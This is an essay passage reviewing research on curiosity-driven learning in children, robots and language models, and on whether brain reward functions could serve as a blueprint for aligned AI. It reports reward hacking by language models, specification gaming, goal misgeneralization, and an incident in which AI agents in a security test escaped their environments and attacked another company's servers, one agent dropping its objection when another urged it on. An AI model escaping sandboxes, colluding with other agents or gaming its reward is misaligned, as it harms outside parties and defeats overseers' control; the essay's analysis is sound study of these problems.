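Lidayan and colleagues then calculated how much entropy, information gain and empowerment each player achieved, and checked whether players with more of each made more progress. Entropy here measures how evenly a player spread their time over different situations. A player who spends all their time in one situation has an entropy of zero, and one who divides it equally among eight has 3 bits.

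In an earlier preprint with the same title, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) found no reliable link between information gain and people's progress. The published version reports a link in adults, but not for the children's overall progress.

| Measure | Linked to progress in the preprint | Published version, adults | Published version, children |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
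| Empowerment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information gain | No | Yes | Weakly or not at all |

A link that appears in one analysis of two dozen adults but not in another is unreliable. The links with entropy and empowerment are more consistent. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration*, a shorter workshop version, also reports them.

The formula for information gain helps explain why the measure performed poorly. A player scores 0.69 the first time they try an action in a particular situation, 0.41 the second time and 0.10 the tenth, and the scores are averaged over all their attempts. Someone who tries ten different things once each averages 0.69, while someone who does one thing ten times averages 0.24. The formula ignores whether an action works, so a first attempt to make a sword out of nothing while facing a lake scores the same as a first successful attempt to make a pickaxe. Lidayan and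 colleagues suggest that children tried as many things as adults but chose more that could not work.

Entropy and empowerment have the opposite advantage. The team defined a situation partly by what the player was carrying, so making a pickaxe put the player in a new situation, and using it led to several more. Players who reached many milestones were therefore almost certain to score well on entropy, and probably on empowerment too, because the team added it up over all situations. The correlations would look much the same if players had only been trying to make things.

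Lidayan and colleagues suggest that empowerment drives human exploration and partly explains why adults outdid the agents. There is reason to doubt this, because their NovelD agent achieved more empowerment than the children did without being rewarded for it. If an agent can gain control over its world as a side effect of seeking novelty, so can a person. A direct test would be to reward an agent for empowerment and see whether it played more like an adult, but the team did not do this because calculating empowerment in such a large game takes too much computing power.

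The team also noticed that entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. They propose combining the two, with entropy guiding an agent early on and empowerment guiding it later. This may work well, since Fryderyk Mantiuk, Hanqi Zhou and Charley Wu reported in 2025 that an agent in a simple simulated world explored better when it pursued both curiosity and empowerment. But in Crafter, entropy and empowerment followed the same pattern in every group, whatever its reward, so the pattern probably reflects the game and the formulas more than the players' motives.

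### Children who talked to themselves

Many players talked to themselves during the game, children about twice as much as adults. A language model sorted the remarks of the 10 children and 12 adults who had said enough to analyse. About 21% of the children's remarks stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", compared with 10% of the adults'. Among the children, stating goals more often correlated very strongly with reaching more milestones per game (r = 0.80), while asking questions showed no correlation.

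With ten children, a correlation that strong can easily shrink in a replication, and the team calls the analysis exploratory. Children who were doing well may also have had more goals to talk about. The result is still interesting because neither curious agent set itself goals. If stating a goal does help children, an agent will need a way to invent goals, as well as a better curiosity formula, to explore as they do. Those goals could resemble the small scoring programs that Davidson's team studied.

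### Robots that learned commands by playing

Other researchers have used curiosity-driven machines to study how children learn. In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026) built a simulated robot with two wheels, an arm, a crude camera and touch sensors. Each trial began with a command made of a verb, a colour and a shape, such as "push left green pole". The robot practised 60 of the 180 possible commands and faced the other 120 only in tests, so to pass them it had to learn what each word contributed to a command.

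The robot's reward had three parts:

reward = weight × change in beliefs + points for obeying the command + weight × randomness of movement

The information gain from each observation is the change it causes in the robot's beliefs. The robot kept looking for events that would change its beliefs, while its model of the world learned to make those changes smaller. As the robot learned, steadily fewer such events remained.

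After 60,000 rounds of training, curious robots carried out 85% of the commands they had never practised, while robots without the curiosity term managed 41%. The robots without it reached 81% after 120,000 rounds, so curiosity made learning about twice as fast but was not necessary for it. In *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, a press release from OIST, the Okinawa institute where the team works, Tinker describes this as reaching an apparently genuine understanding of language in half the time. The results support "half the time", but the understanding is limited to 17 words and phrases and how to act on them.

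The experiment's feedback voice may explain why curiosity helped. Whenever the robot did something that matched one of the commands, the voice named that action, even if the robot had been told to do something else. A robot that knocked things about aimlessly would often hear the right words for what it had just done. The most successful robots also earned a curiosity reward for unexpected words from this voice, and did better than robots rewarded only for curiosity about what they saw and felt. A machine without such constant feedback might gain much less from playing.

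The formula may also have a weakness, because it rewards changes in the robot's beliefs about its current situation rather than about how the world works. Each roll of a die changes what someone believes about the current situation, however well they understand dice. The robot could therefore still get stuck in front of a television showing static, though its arena contained nothing like one.

### Mistakes like a toddler's

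Halfway through training, the curious robots often ignored their commands and knocked objects over, which Tinker compares to a child playing. They also reproduced a well-known pattern in how children learn grammar. English-speaking children often say "went" at first, then "goed" once they learn the past-tense rule, and finally "went" again. To imitate this, the team swapped the meanings of two commands, so the robot earned its reward for "watch magenta pillar" only if it went near the green pole, and vice versa. In nine of ten robots, success on the swapped commands rose, fell as the robot learned the general rule, and then recovered. Final success averaged 51% and ranged from 5% to 90%.

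This behaviour is childlike, but it provides little evidence about curiosity. The comparison robots had no swapped commands, but testing the role of curiosity required robots that had swapped commands and no curiosity. Neural networks that learned English verbs in the 1980s showed the same dip without intrinsic rewards. The dip seems to come from learning a rule and its exceptions in the same network.

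Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) reported another resemblance in a preprint. Simple actions came before complex ones, much as one might expect in a baby, with watching first, then approaching, and touching and pushing later. In the published version, which has the same title, only pushing to the left and right clearly lagged behind, and according to the paper, the results only partly support the idea.

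Third, robots with a larger vocabulary were much better at unfamiliar commands. With 48 possible commands instead of 180, success fell below 30%. The team connects this to an old puzzle in linguistics, how children learn so much from so few examples. However, the robots always practised a third of the commands, 16 with the small vocabulary and 60 with the large one, so the number of examples increased along with their variety.

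The robots' faster learning also has no clear counterpart in toddlers yet. *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants' Novel Word Learning* (Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports the Lancaster experiment, in which toddlers learned new words no better when they chose, by looking, what to hear about. The two studies are compatible, because the robots learned by moving things around over tens of thousands of trials and the toddlers only by looking. But explaining children's fast learning by their curiosity requires evidence that curiosity makes them learn faster. Jun Tani, who leads the Okinawa group, warns that the robots do not think like children.

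### Starting from infants' own behaviour

Evidence from a machine counts for more if the machine's curiosity is based on measurements of real infants. Twomey and Westermann (2017), in *Curiosity‐based learning in infants*, took a step in this direction by building a neural network that learned visual categories and checking it against existing data from babies. They then let the network choose what to look at next, using either a curiosity rule or one of three alternatives. It learned most when it chose whatever was most novel relative to what it already knew. The best choice changed as it learned, so no fixed level of complexity was always right. This shows which of the four rules worked best for a learner of that kind. It doesn't show whether babies use that rule, because the comparison with babies covered how the network learned categories and not how it chose what to look at.

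In a much larger project that appeared in 2026, Poli and colleagues first tested how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explored (summary quoted in Bownds, 2026, *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*). They then built the same kind of curiosity into artificial networks, which selected which of 20 cognitive tasks to practise and worked under physical limits like those of a brain. The networks' connections developed as human synapses do, and their overall architecture came to resemble that of an adult brain. The networks could also combine familiar elements to deal with new cases. Poli and colleagues conclude that curiosity is a cause of the brain's complexity as well as a result of it.

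The networks show that curiosity and physical limits together are enough to produce these brain-like features, but not how much curiosity contributes. Jascha Achterberg and colleagues found in 2023 that networks which had to keep their connections short developed several brain-like features without any curiosity. A natural test would compare networks with the same physical limits, some choosing their own tasks and others getting them in random order. Choosing among 20 tasks is also very different from choosing whether to look at a screen, which is what most infant studies measure. Bownds, a blogger who says he is not qualified to judge the details, points out that a model can reproduce selected properties of the brain without developing the way infants' brains do.

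### A caregiver who responds

Curiosity can also make an agent look sociable. *Learning in Social Environments with Curious Neural Agents*, from a group at Stanford, describes an agent placed among simulated characters that chased things, played peekaboo or copied what it did. The agent was rewarded for learning progress, measured by comparing its current predictions with those of an older version of itself. This reward made it efficient at learning to predict the other characters.

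In 2023 Chris Doyle and colleagues built a virtual infant with a virtual caregiver who responded to it playfully. The infant received no reward for company or approval. The researchers rewarded different versions of it for surprise, uncertainty, novelty or learning progress, and every version discovered that the caregiver responded. Rewards for novelty and uncertainty worked best at triggering the caregiver's responses and producing varied experience. An infant that learned with an attentive caregiver also became better at predicting difficult scenes.

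An agent can keep returning to a responsive partner without having any social reward, because the partner may be the most interesting thing in its environment. Curiosity could also explain some of what babies do, such as babbling more when their mothers answer promptly. But the need for company in mice grows during isolation and fades after an hour together, and a reward for novelty or surprise would not produce that pattern when the companion is a familiar sister.

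### Curiosity and confidence in language models

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Models trained this way tend to converge early on one style of solution. In 2025 Runpeng Dai and colleagues added a curiosity bonus to counter this. It rewarded a model for answers to which it had assigned low probability, and when several estimates of the value function differed. Their models scored about 3 points higher on problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition than models trained without the bonus.

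In 2025, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues trained a model without checking its answers, rewarding it only for being certain about each word it wrote. After training on mathematics problems, a small model did about as well on mathematics as one rewarded for correct answers, and it improved more at writing programs. Researchers call such rewards intrinsic because the model computes them itself, though in this loose sense every reward an animal receives is intrinsic too. Rewarding certainty has nearly the opposite effect of rewarding curiosity, because the model gets the most reward by staying with what it is already sure of.

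Rewards of this kind are easy to exploit. In one of Zhao's experiments, a fixed copy of the model judged how certain each answer was. The model in training learned to end its answer with a second problem it had already solved, which raised its score but didn't help answer the original question. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Its accuracy rose at first but collapsed in long training runs, because the model could earn full reward by giving the same answer every time.

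In the same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with random rewards, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when correct answers were rewarded. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Some models evidently have abilities that almost any training of this kind brings out. A gain from a certainty reward therefore does not prove that certainty was a good thing to reward, particularly in Zhao's main experiments, which used Qwen models.

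Learning progress is more promising as a way to choose what a model should practise. A model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or always fails. Loris Gaven, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent a text game with a very large number of goals, many of them impossible. The agent learned to predict its own progress on each goal, including untried goals that resembled ones it had tried. In their experiments, only this method enabled the agent to master all the achievable goals. The external reward still determined success, so the agent could not raise its score by wrongly judging that it had succeeded.

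These studies measure performance and don't test claims about children. Most used small models, and the leading companies publish little about the rewards used to train their strongest ones. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) compares adults and language models on a puzzle in which certain objects set off a machine, either alone or only in combination. Some of the best models were nearly as accurate as the adults but often chose less informative tests, so there is room for improvement.

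### Play without a curiosity reward

In October 2026, researchers at MIT described an experiment in which a language model seemed to play. They put copies of Claude Opus 4.7, which they nicknamed Eko, on a simulated desert island for 30 hours, with no task and no reward. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, some copies set out to climb the island's highest point or to see how high they could throw a block. One arranged blocks into hearts, its own name and the constellation Cassiopeia. Another invented a kind of basketball and a game like "the floor is lava". *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) also mentions temples and mandalas.

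The MIT team argues that the agents' behavior meets four criteria for play from animal research, because the agents invented rules and challenges, repeated activities with variations, pretended that objects were something else, and pursued goals for their own sake. Antonio Norelli, one of the lead authors, describes the work as a step towards machines that learn without anyone providing examples or rewards.

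This behaviour is more childlike than anything the robot dog or the Okinawa robots did, yet the experiment gave the agents no reward for novelty, learning progress or empowerment. The behaviour most likely comes from the human writing that language models learn from, which includes many descriptions of children's games and of people stranded on islands. Children teach one another the game "the floor is lava", and an agent that had not learned from such writing would be very unlikely to invent it. The agents may have been reproducing what people do when they have nothing to do, which would make them poor evidence about where play comes from in children, who start playing before they can read or follow a story.

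## The argument from brains to artificial reward functions

The usual argument for giving machines human drives is that humans learn from rewards that evolution supplied, and most of them grow up curious, able and fairly kind, so a machine with similar rewards might do the same. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told the podcast host Middlebrooks (2024) that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, was in some sense the most fundamental question on which AI could learn from biology. How much AI can learn depends on whether researchers treat human motivation as a source of ideas, as a proof that something is possible, or as a blueprint.

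### Ideas, proof and blueprint

Borrowing an idea from brain research requires the least evidence. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program partly imitated the way the hippocampus replays past experience. The program would have scored just as well if neuroscientists had been wrong about the hippocampus. A borrowed idea needs only a fair comparison between machines that use it and machines that don't, such as the one that showed how much a novelty bonus helped in Montezuma's Revenge.

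The human case may also prove that some reward function, in some learner, produces a decent agent. Birds similarly proved that heavier-than-air flight is possible, which encouraged inventors but did not show them how to build a wing. To apply the human proof to a machine, researchers need evidence that people are decent in circumstances like the machine's. Most people behave well among neighbours of roughly equal strength who can challenge them. People with unchecked power have behaved much worse, and a machine that can run thousands of copies of itself may be closer to their position.

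Using the brain as a blueprint means copying its reward function in the hope of getting the same traits. That argument has four premises:

1. The brain has a small innate reward function, separate from what it learns.
2. This function, and not the human body, childhood or culture, produces the traits people admire.
3. It would produce the same traits in another kind of learner.
4. The resulting agent will pursue what its designer meant the reward to secure.

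All four premises have to be true for the argument to work. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only a 24% chance.

### Does the brain have a small innate reward function?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume. Its output is mostly useless at birth, but over the years it learns to model the world, make plans and predict how well they will work. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify its circuits in detail. It runs inborn reactions such as shivering, and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. On this account, people learn social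 deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because different steering subsystems train fairly similar learning subsystems.

A reward function can be a small part of a program and still strongly influence what the program learns to do. A game-playing program that gets +1 for winning and −1 for losing becomes good at winning, but the same program becomes just as good at losing if the two signs are swapped.

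It is harder to see how fixed circuits could reward anything abstract. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires may feel ashamed, but no genome could fix in advance which of her neurons would come to represent colleagues. Byrnes proposes a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors and expects to find mainly in and around the striatum. Asterisk uses laughter as an example. An inborn circuit makes a baby laugh when she meets a mild sign of danger, such as tickling, but is otherwise safe. A Thought Assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict when that circuit will fire. Connections from neurons that improve the prediction stay strong, and the others weaken. Years later, an awkward moment at a dinner party can activate some of the same learned patterns. The assessor then predicts laughter and the inborn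 circuit responds, even though that circuit cannot recognise a dinner party.

Hunger provides some of the best evidence that a few cells can govern a large brain. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate one type of neuron in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice, and the mice began to eat within minutes. Activating about 800 of these neurons was enough, out of roughly 70 million in the whole brain. The essay in Asterisk also cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if most of the brain's specialised circuits had evolved there.

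### Knowing and caring

Zador makes a similar case in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026). He starts with an incident that July, when about 1,200 AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their separate environments. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face, that lasted several days. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went back to work when another agent urged it on. Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules and did not care. By his definitions, a system knows that an action is harmful if it represents that fact somewhere, and cares if the fact changes what it does.

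In his view, biological brains manage this better because a small set of wants keeps lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Language models learn mostly from text, and a final round of training then rewards helpful, harmless behaviour. The Transmitter compares the result to a veneer that people can easily strip away.

Hunger can occupy people's thoughts for months without controlling what they do. In 1945 Ancel Keys kept 36 healthy volunteers, all conscientious objectors, on about half their usual food for 24 weeks at the University of Minnesota. They became preoccupied with food and lost interest in most other things, and some started collecting cookbooks. Most still kept to the diet because they wanted the results to help starving people in Europe, a goal nobody is born with.

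Human wants might not have stopped the agents at OpenAI either. In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment, in the early 1960s, volunteers believed they were giving another man electric shocks. Many protested, but 26 of the 40 continued to the highest setting when the experimenter told them to go on. By Zador's definition, those 26 knew but did not care enough. Innate wants may make a system's motives more stable without making them good.

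### Many circuits and more than one signal

The steering subsystem is small in volume but complex. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes recommends looking in the hypothalamus and brainstem for many small components that each serve the animal's fitness in a specific way. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. An engineer who wanted to copy this system would have many circuits to copy, most of them unmapped, and would not know which ones matter for kindness or honesty.

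The innate part is also hard to separate from what develops later. In 2005 Serge Luquet and colleagues killed the same type of hunger neuron in mice. Adult mice stopped eating and starved, but mice that lost the cells soon after birth grew up eating almost normally. Something else in the developing brain must have taken over their role. An animal may also have to learn part of its reward function, as the finches show.

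A further objection is that the brain may not do reinforcement learning in the engineering sense. In the broad sense that comes from psychology, the term covers any process that makes an animal more likely to repeat what turned out well. Brains do this, but an animal can also do it without one. In 1962 Adrian Horridge showed that a headless cockroach can learn to keep its leg raised to avoid shocks. In the narrower engineering sense, an agent tries to maximise a discounted sum of future rewards, and some neuroscientists doubt that brains do anything so specific. Byrnes replies that if the brain's algorithm turned up on a code-sharing site, engineers would call it reinforcement learning. Even if that is true, the blueprint argument still requires a function that someone can write down.

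One difficulty is that a brain may have many teaching signals, whereas an artificial agent usually has one reward number. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain structure where it learns associations.

Neuroscientists also disagree about what dopamine signals mean. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) gave mice sugar water at random times and found that the mice's dopamine response grew with experience. If dopamine signaled prediction errors, the response should have been large at first and not grown, because every drop was a surprise. Jeong and colleagues propose that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to look back for its cause. The prediction-error theory still has many defenders, and the basic findings behind it are not in doubt.

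Another experiment raises a problem for the idea that an animal acts on stored values. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats badly short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed up and nibbled it, even though they had not tasted the water since becoming short of salt. A value learned from earlier squirts would have kept them away, so their brains must have combined what they remembered about the lever with what their bodies now needed.

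The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. The brain very probably has inborn circuits that guide what it learns, but nobody can yet write them down as a reward function.

### Reward function or upbringing?

Some evidence suggests that innate motives matter for good character. Psychopaths can be intelligent and describe moral rules accurately, but the rules have little influence on them. Byrnes takes this as evidence that social instincts are separate from intelligence, and that the wish to behave ethically depends on those instincts. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues studied callousness in thousands of seven-year-old twins and estimated that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest.

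The heritability estimate does not show that callous children differ from others in their reward function. A gene could make a child callous by weakening fear, reducing attention to other people's eyes, or slowing learning from punishment. The estimate also applies to children whose upbringings were fairly similar by world standards, so genes explain more of the variation than they would if upbringings differed more.

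Larger differences in upbringing have large effects. Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues (2017) followed children whom British families had adopted from Romanian orphanages. Those who had spent more than six months there were more likely to have social difficulties, including being too familiar with strangers, and these often lasted into their twenties. The children who left earlier did much better, and there is no reason to think the two groups were born with different drives.

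Culture also shapes behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) ran it in 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Homicide in England has fallen from around 20 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to around 1, too quickly for genetic change to explain.

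Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, emphasizes rules and institutions. He points to simulated markets in which traders with little or no intelligence produce believable results, apparently because the trading rules largely determine the outcome. He also argues that people usually cannot calculate the rewards of a choice such as starting a business, and so fall back on norms, customs and habits. His argument about crime is less persuasive. He points out that criminals often earn less over their lives than they could have earned lawfully, but this is evidence only against money being the reward. They might choose crime for excitement or the respect of friends.

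Innate rewards still matter, because an upbringing only works if the child can respond to it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald. After nine months Gua obeyed many spoken requests but had not learned to speak, and Donald had begun to imitate her food calls. Gua differed from Donald in much more than her reward function, so we can't tell from this case which difference mattered. But it makes it very unlikely that growing up in a human home would be enough for every kind of learner.

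Innate rewards are probably necessary for the traits people admire, but they are clearly not sufficient. A designer who copied these rewards into a machine would also have to give it something like a childhood, and perhaps a society where it depended on others who could hold it accountable.

### The best reward depends on the learner

Suppose a designer had an exact description of the human reward function. It might still have different effects in a machine. In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, studied what they call the optimal reward problem. They separate the reward function, which an agent learns from, from a fitness function, which measures how well its life went. Then they look for:

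best reward function = the one that gives this agent the highest average fitness across the environments it may face

Rewarding an agent for fitness itself can fail badly. In one simulation, a bird lives on a three-by-three grid whose walls turn each row into a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the far end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it, and it plans as if its current view contained everything relevant, so it ignores which corridors it has just found empty.

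| What the bird gets reward for | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Eating | 1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 61 |
| Eating, and even more for actions it has not taken lately | 409 |

The bird that got reward only for eating kept planning to find worms where it had found them before, and got stuck. The best reward function gave eating a weight of 0.15 and a recency bonus a weight of 0.99. The bonus is 1 − 1 ÷ (steps since the bird last took that action in that place), so repeating an action after two steps earns 0.5 and repeating it after a hundred steps earns 0.99. The bonus kept the bird moving from corridor to corridor, which made up for its poor memory.

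Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, it moved at random whatever the reward. With a few steps of planning, the recency bonus helped a lot, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no reward function did better than one that rewarded only eating. In a second experiment, where the bird again could not see distant worms, a bird that kept track of which corridors it had checked ate about 55% more than a bird without that memory did with its best reward function.

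The same reasoning applies to human drives. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that someone with a perfect understanding of the world would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants. On this view, people want food, sex and play because their ancestors lacked that understanding. Human drives would then be partly aids that make up for a short life and limited foresight. Some of our kindness may be such an aid, since it is often safer to treat everyone nearby fairly well than to work out who will return a favour. A machine that could work that out might behave much more coldly under the same rewards.

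A designer may reasonably want a kind machine even if kindness is inefficient, but the simulations also show how much behaviour can change when the reward stays the same and the learner changes. When eating was the only thing rewarded, one simulated bird starved, while another that learned differently foraged perfectly.

The balance between rewards can also matter. Another of Singh's simulated agents lived for 20,000 steps in an area with two boxes, which contained food only in the second half of its life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions searched penalized a hungry agent slightly less while it was opening a box (−0.01 instead of −0.05). That was enough to make the agent practise on the empty boxes, so it was ready when the food came. Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

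### Machines that have already read about us

Today's most capable systems also start out very differently from infants. Before developers reward a language model for anything, they train it to predict an enormous amount of human writing, so it can already imitate human goals, as the copies of Claude on the desert island did. A reward for curiosity or approval would modify habits the model already has, whereas in an infant it helps to form them. The same reward can also affect two language models very differently, as random rewards did with Qwen and models from other families.

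Zador told Middlebrooks that transformers, the networks behind language models, bear very little resemblance to anything he expects to find in the brain. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, still holds that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm different from language models and more powerful. His work is meant for future machines that use a similar algorithm. The essay in Asterisk acknowledges that if language models turn out to be enough, his account of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

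Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, propose a machine that learns in a more childlike way. Its System A learns by observation and its System B by acting. System M monitors signals such as uncertainty, prediction error and, in a robot, low energy or damage. It controls when the machine observes, acts or replays its memories, and can supply internal rewards. System M stays fixed throughout the machine's life, but an outer search, analogous to evolution, adjusts it and the starting state of Systems A and B over many simulated lives.

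This search would find reward signals that suit the machine, rather than copying human rewards into a learner they don't suit. In effect, it would solve a large version of the optimal reward problem. It would also take a great deal of computation. Each simulated life gives the outer search only one result, so a million results from lives of a million experiences each would require a trillion experiences. Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous machines that can learn about anything are probably decades away.

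The proposal requires designers to write the fitness function and choose the environments. A fitness function for catching worms is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one for decency. Natural selection didn't select for decency directly either, since it favoured whatever left more descendants. Dupoux and colleagues say that alignment will depend on designing the fitness function and environments carefully, so designers still have to specify good behaviour, though no longer directly in a reward function.

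### When the reward and the aim come apart

The last premise is that an agent with the right reward will pursue what the reward was for. *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (Page, 2026) describes misalignment as a mismatch between what a designer built an agent for and what the agent comes to want. Humans are a well-known example, if we treat evolution as the designer and descendants as the aim.

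Sex is rewarding because, for most of human history, it led to children. With contraception, people can have the reward without the children, and in 2023 South Korea's fertility rate was 0.72 children per woman. Machines can similarly earn high reward in an unintended way, which is called specification gaming. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and although it crashed and caught fire, it scored about 20% more than human players. Glukhov imagines a kitchen robot that earns reward for cleanliness and removes every source of mess, including the children.

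Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so someone who takes them gets a strong reward signal for doing nothing useful. Yet most people who have never tried heroin don't want to, even though they believe it would feel wonderful. They want to keep their jobs and look after their families. Those goals grew out of ordinary rewards, but they now lead people to turn down a larger reward.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent learns a goal that matches the reward during training but differs from it in a new situation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) produced it in a simple video game by rewarding an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far right. It could still jump over obstacles and avoid monsters, but it had learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin.

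| Case | Reward | Designer's aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Couple using contraception | High | Missed |
| Boat circling in the lagoon | High | Missed |
| Agent running past the coin | Low | Missed |
| Person refusing heroin | Lower than it could be | Met |

The first two rows are examples of specification gaming, and the last two are examples of goal misgeneralization. Some writers on AI safety treat descendants as evolution's reward, which makes contraception a case of misgeneralization too. Under either label, a designer needs to check both whether the reward matches the aim and what the agent has learned to pursue.

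Refusing heroin is not a failure in evolutionary terms, because a person who avoids addiction is more likely to raise children. The person's learned goals happen to serve reproduction better than the reward does. A simpler explanation for the refusal is that people expect addiction to deprive them of more reward later than it brings now. That explanation would not apply to a drug that had no ill effects and lasted for life, but many people would still refuse it because they want their families to be well, not merely to feel that they are.

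A designer would like a machine to refuse to alter its own reward signal, much as a person might refuse heroin. Humans show that a learner can come to care about things other than its reward, but they provide no method for choosing those things. Evolution could not steer people back towards having children once contraception became common. Designers have an advantage over evolution because they can test an agent in new situations and change its rewards within days. But they can correct only the failures they notice, and an agent that has learned the wrong goal will look well trained until it meets a situation where that goal leads to different behaviour, such as a CoinRun level where the coin has been moved.

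Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If he is right, designers don't need to copy human motives and should concentrate on how an AI behaves in dangerous situations. That behavior is the hardest to test, because a realistic test may itself be dangerous and the AI may recognize an artificial one. Such tests would still be needed if designers did copy human rewards.

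### Wanting and liking

Even a perfect copy of a reward function would reproduce only one part of human motivation. People usually both want and enjoy the good things they get, but Berridge has shown over decades of research that the brain handles wanting and enjoying separately.

Kent Berridge measures enjoyment by facial expression. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine fibres to the forebrain in a group of rats. Without tube feeding, the rats would have starved even with food beside them, but they licked their lips at sugar water as much as before. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues tested mice with about 70% more dopamine than normal between their neurons. These mice ran faster towards a sweet reward and were harder to distract, but showed no extra liking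 when they tasted it.

Liking seems to depend more on the brain's own opioids. In 2005 Peciña and Berridge found a spot of about one cubic millimetre in the rat's nucleus accumbens where an opioid drug greatly increased lip-licking. Berridge and Robinson think addiction sensitises the wanting system and leaves liking unchanged or weaker, which would explain why some addicts crave a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

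Facial expressions are not a direct measure of feeling. In 1973 Jacob Steiner reported that babies born without most of their forebrain make the usual faces at sweet and bitter tastes, and many scientists doubt that these babies feel anything. But in Berridge's experiments, changes in the forebrain alter the expressions, so they are more than a brainstem reflex. Whether or not the expressions measure felt pleasure, researchers can use them to distinguish two processes that people usually both call "reward".

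An artificial reward function does not distinguish wanting from liking. The number r changes what the agent will do, which is closer to what Berridge calls wanting, or to learning, than to liking. Reinforcement learning theory requires only a number to maximise and, as Barto points out, does not refer to pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

### Could a reward signal matter morally?

Some researchers think artificial rewards might still matter morally. Pain makes an animal stop what it is doing, protect itself and avoid the same thing in future. If pain is whatever has these effects, a machine with a signal that has the same effects may have something like pain. In 2014 Brian Tomasik, a writer on animal and machine suffering, argued on such grounds that reinforcement-learning agents deserve a very small but non-zero amount of moral concern. Dupoux and colleagues list the question among the risks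 of their own proposal, because they think the moral status of machines would be unresolved if bodily signals worked in them as pain and fear do in animals.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that negative rewards are suffering. Singh and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best course of action unchanged. This holds as long as the agent can't affect how long it lives. If an agent gets rewards between 0 and 10 and the designer subtracts 10 from each, all its rewards become zero or negative. Yet once the agent has learned the new values, its behaviour and its prediction errors are the same as before. With a discount factor of 0.9, every value falls by 100, so each error changes by −10 from the reward, −90 from the discounted next value and +100 from the current value, which sum to zero. If negative rewards were suffering, the designer could end it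 by adding 10 to every reward, without changing anything the agent did.

Negative prediction errors don't depend on this choice, but they also seem to be a poor measure of suffering. An agent that had fully learned to predict a steady stream of damage would have no prediction errors, and it would be strange to conclude that it was fine. Neither number seems to be what we care about in an animal in pain, though some larger arrangement of attention, memory and bodily signals might be.

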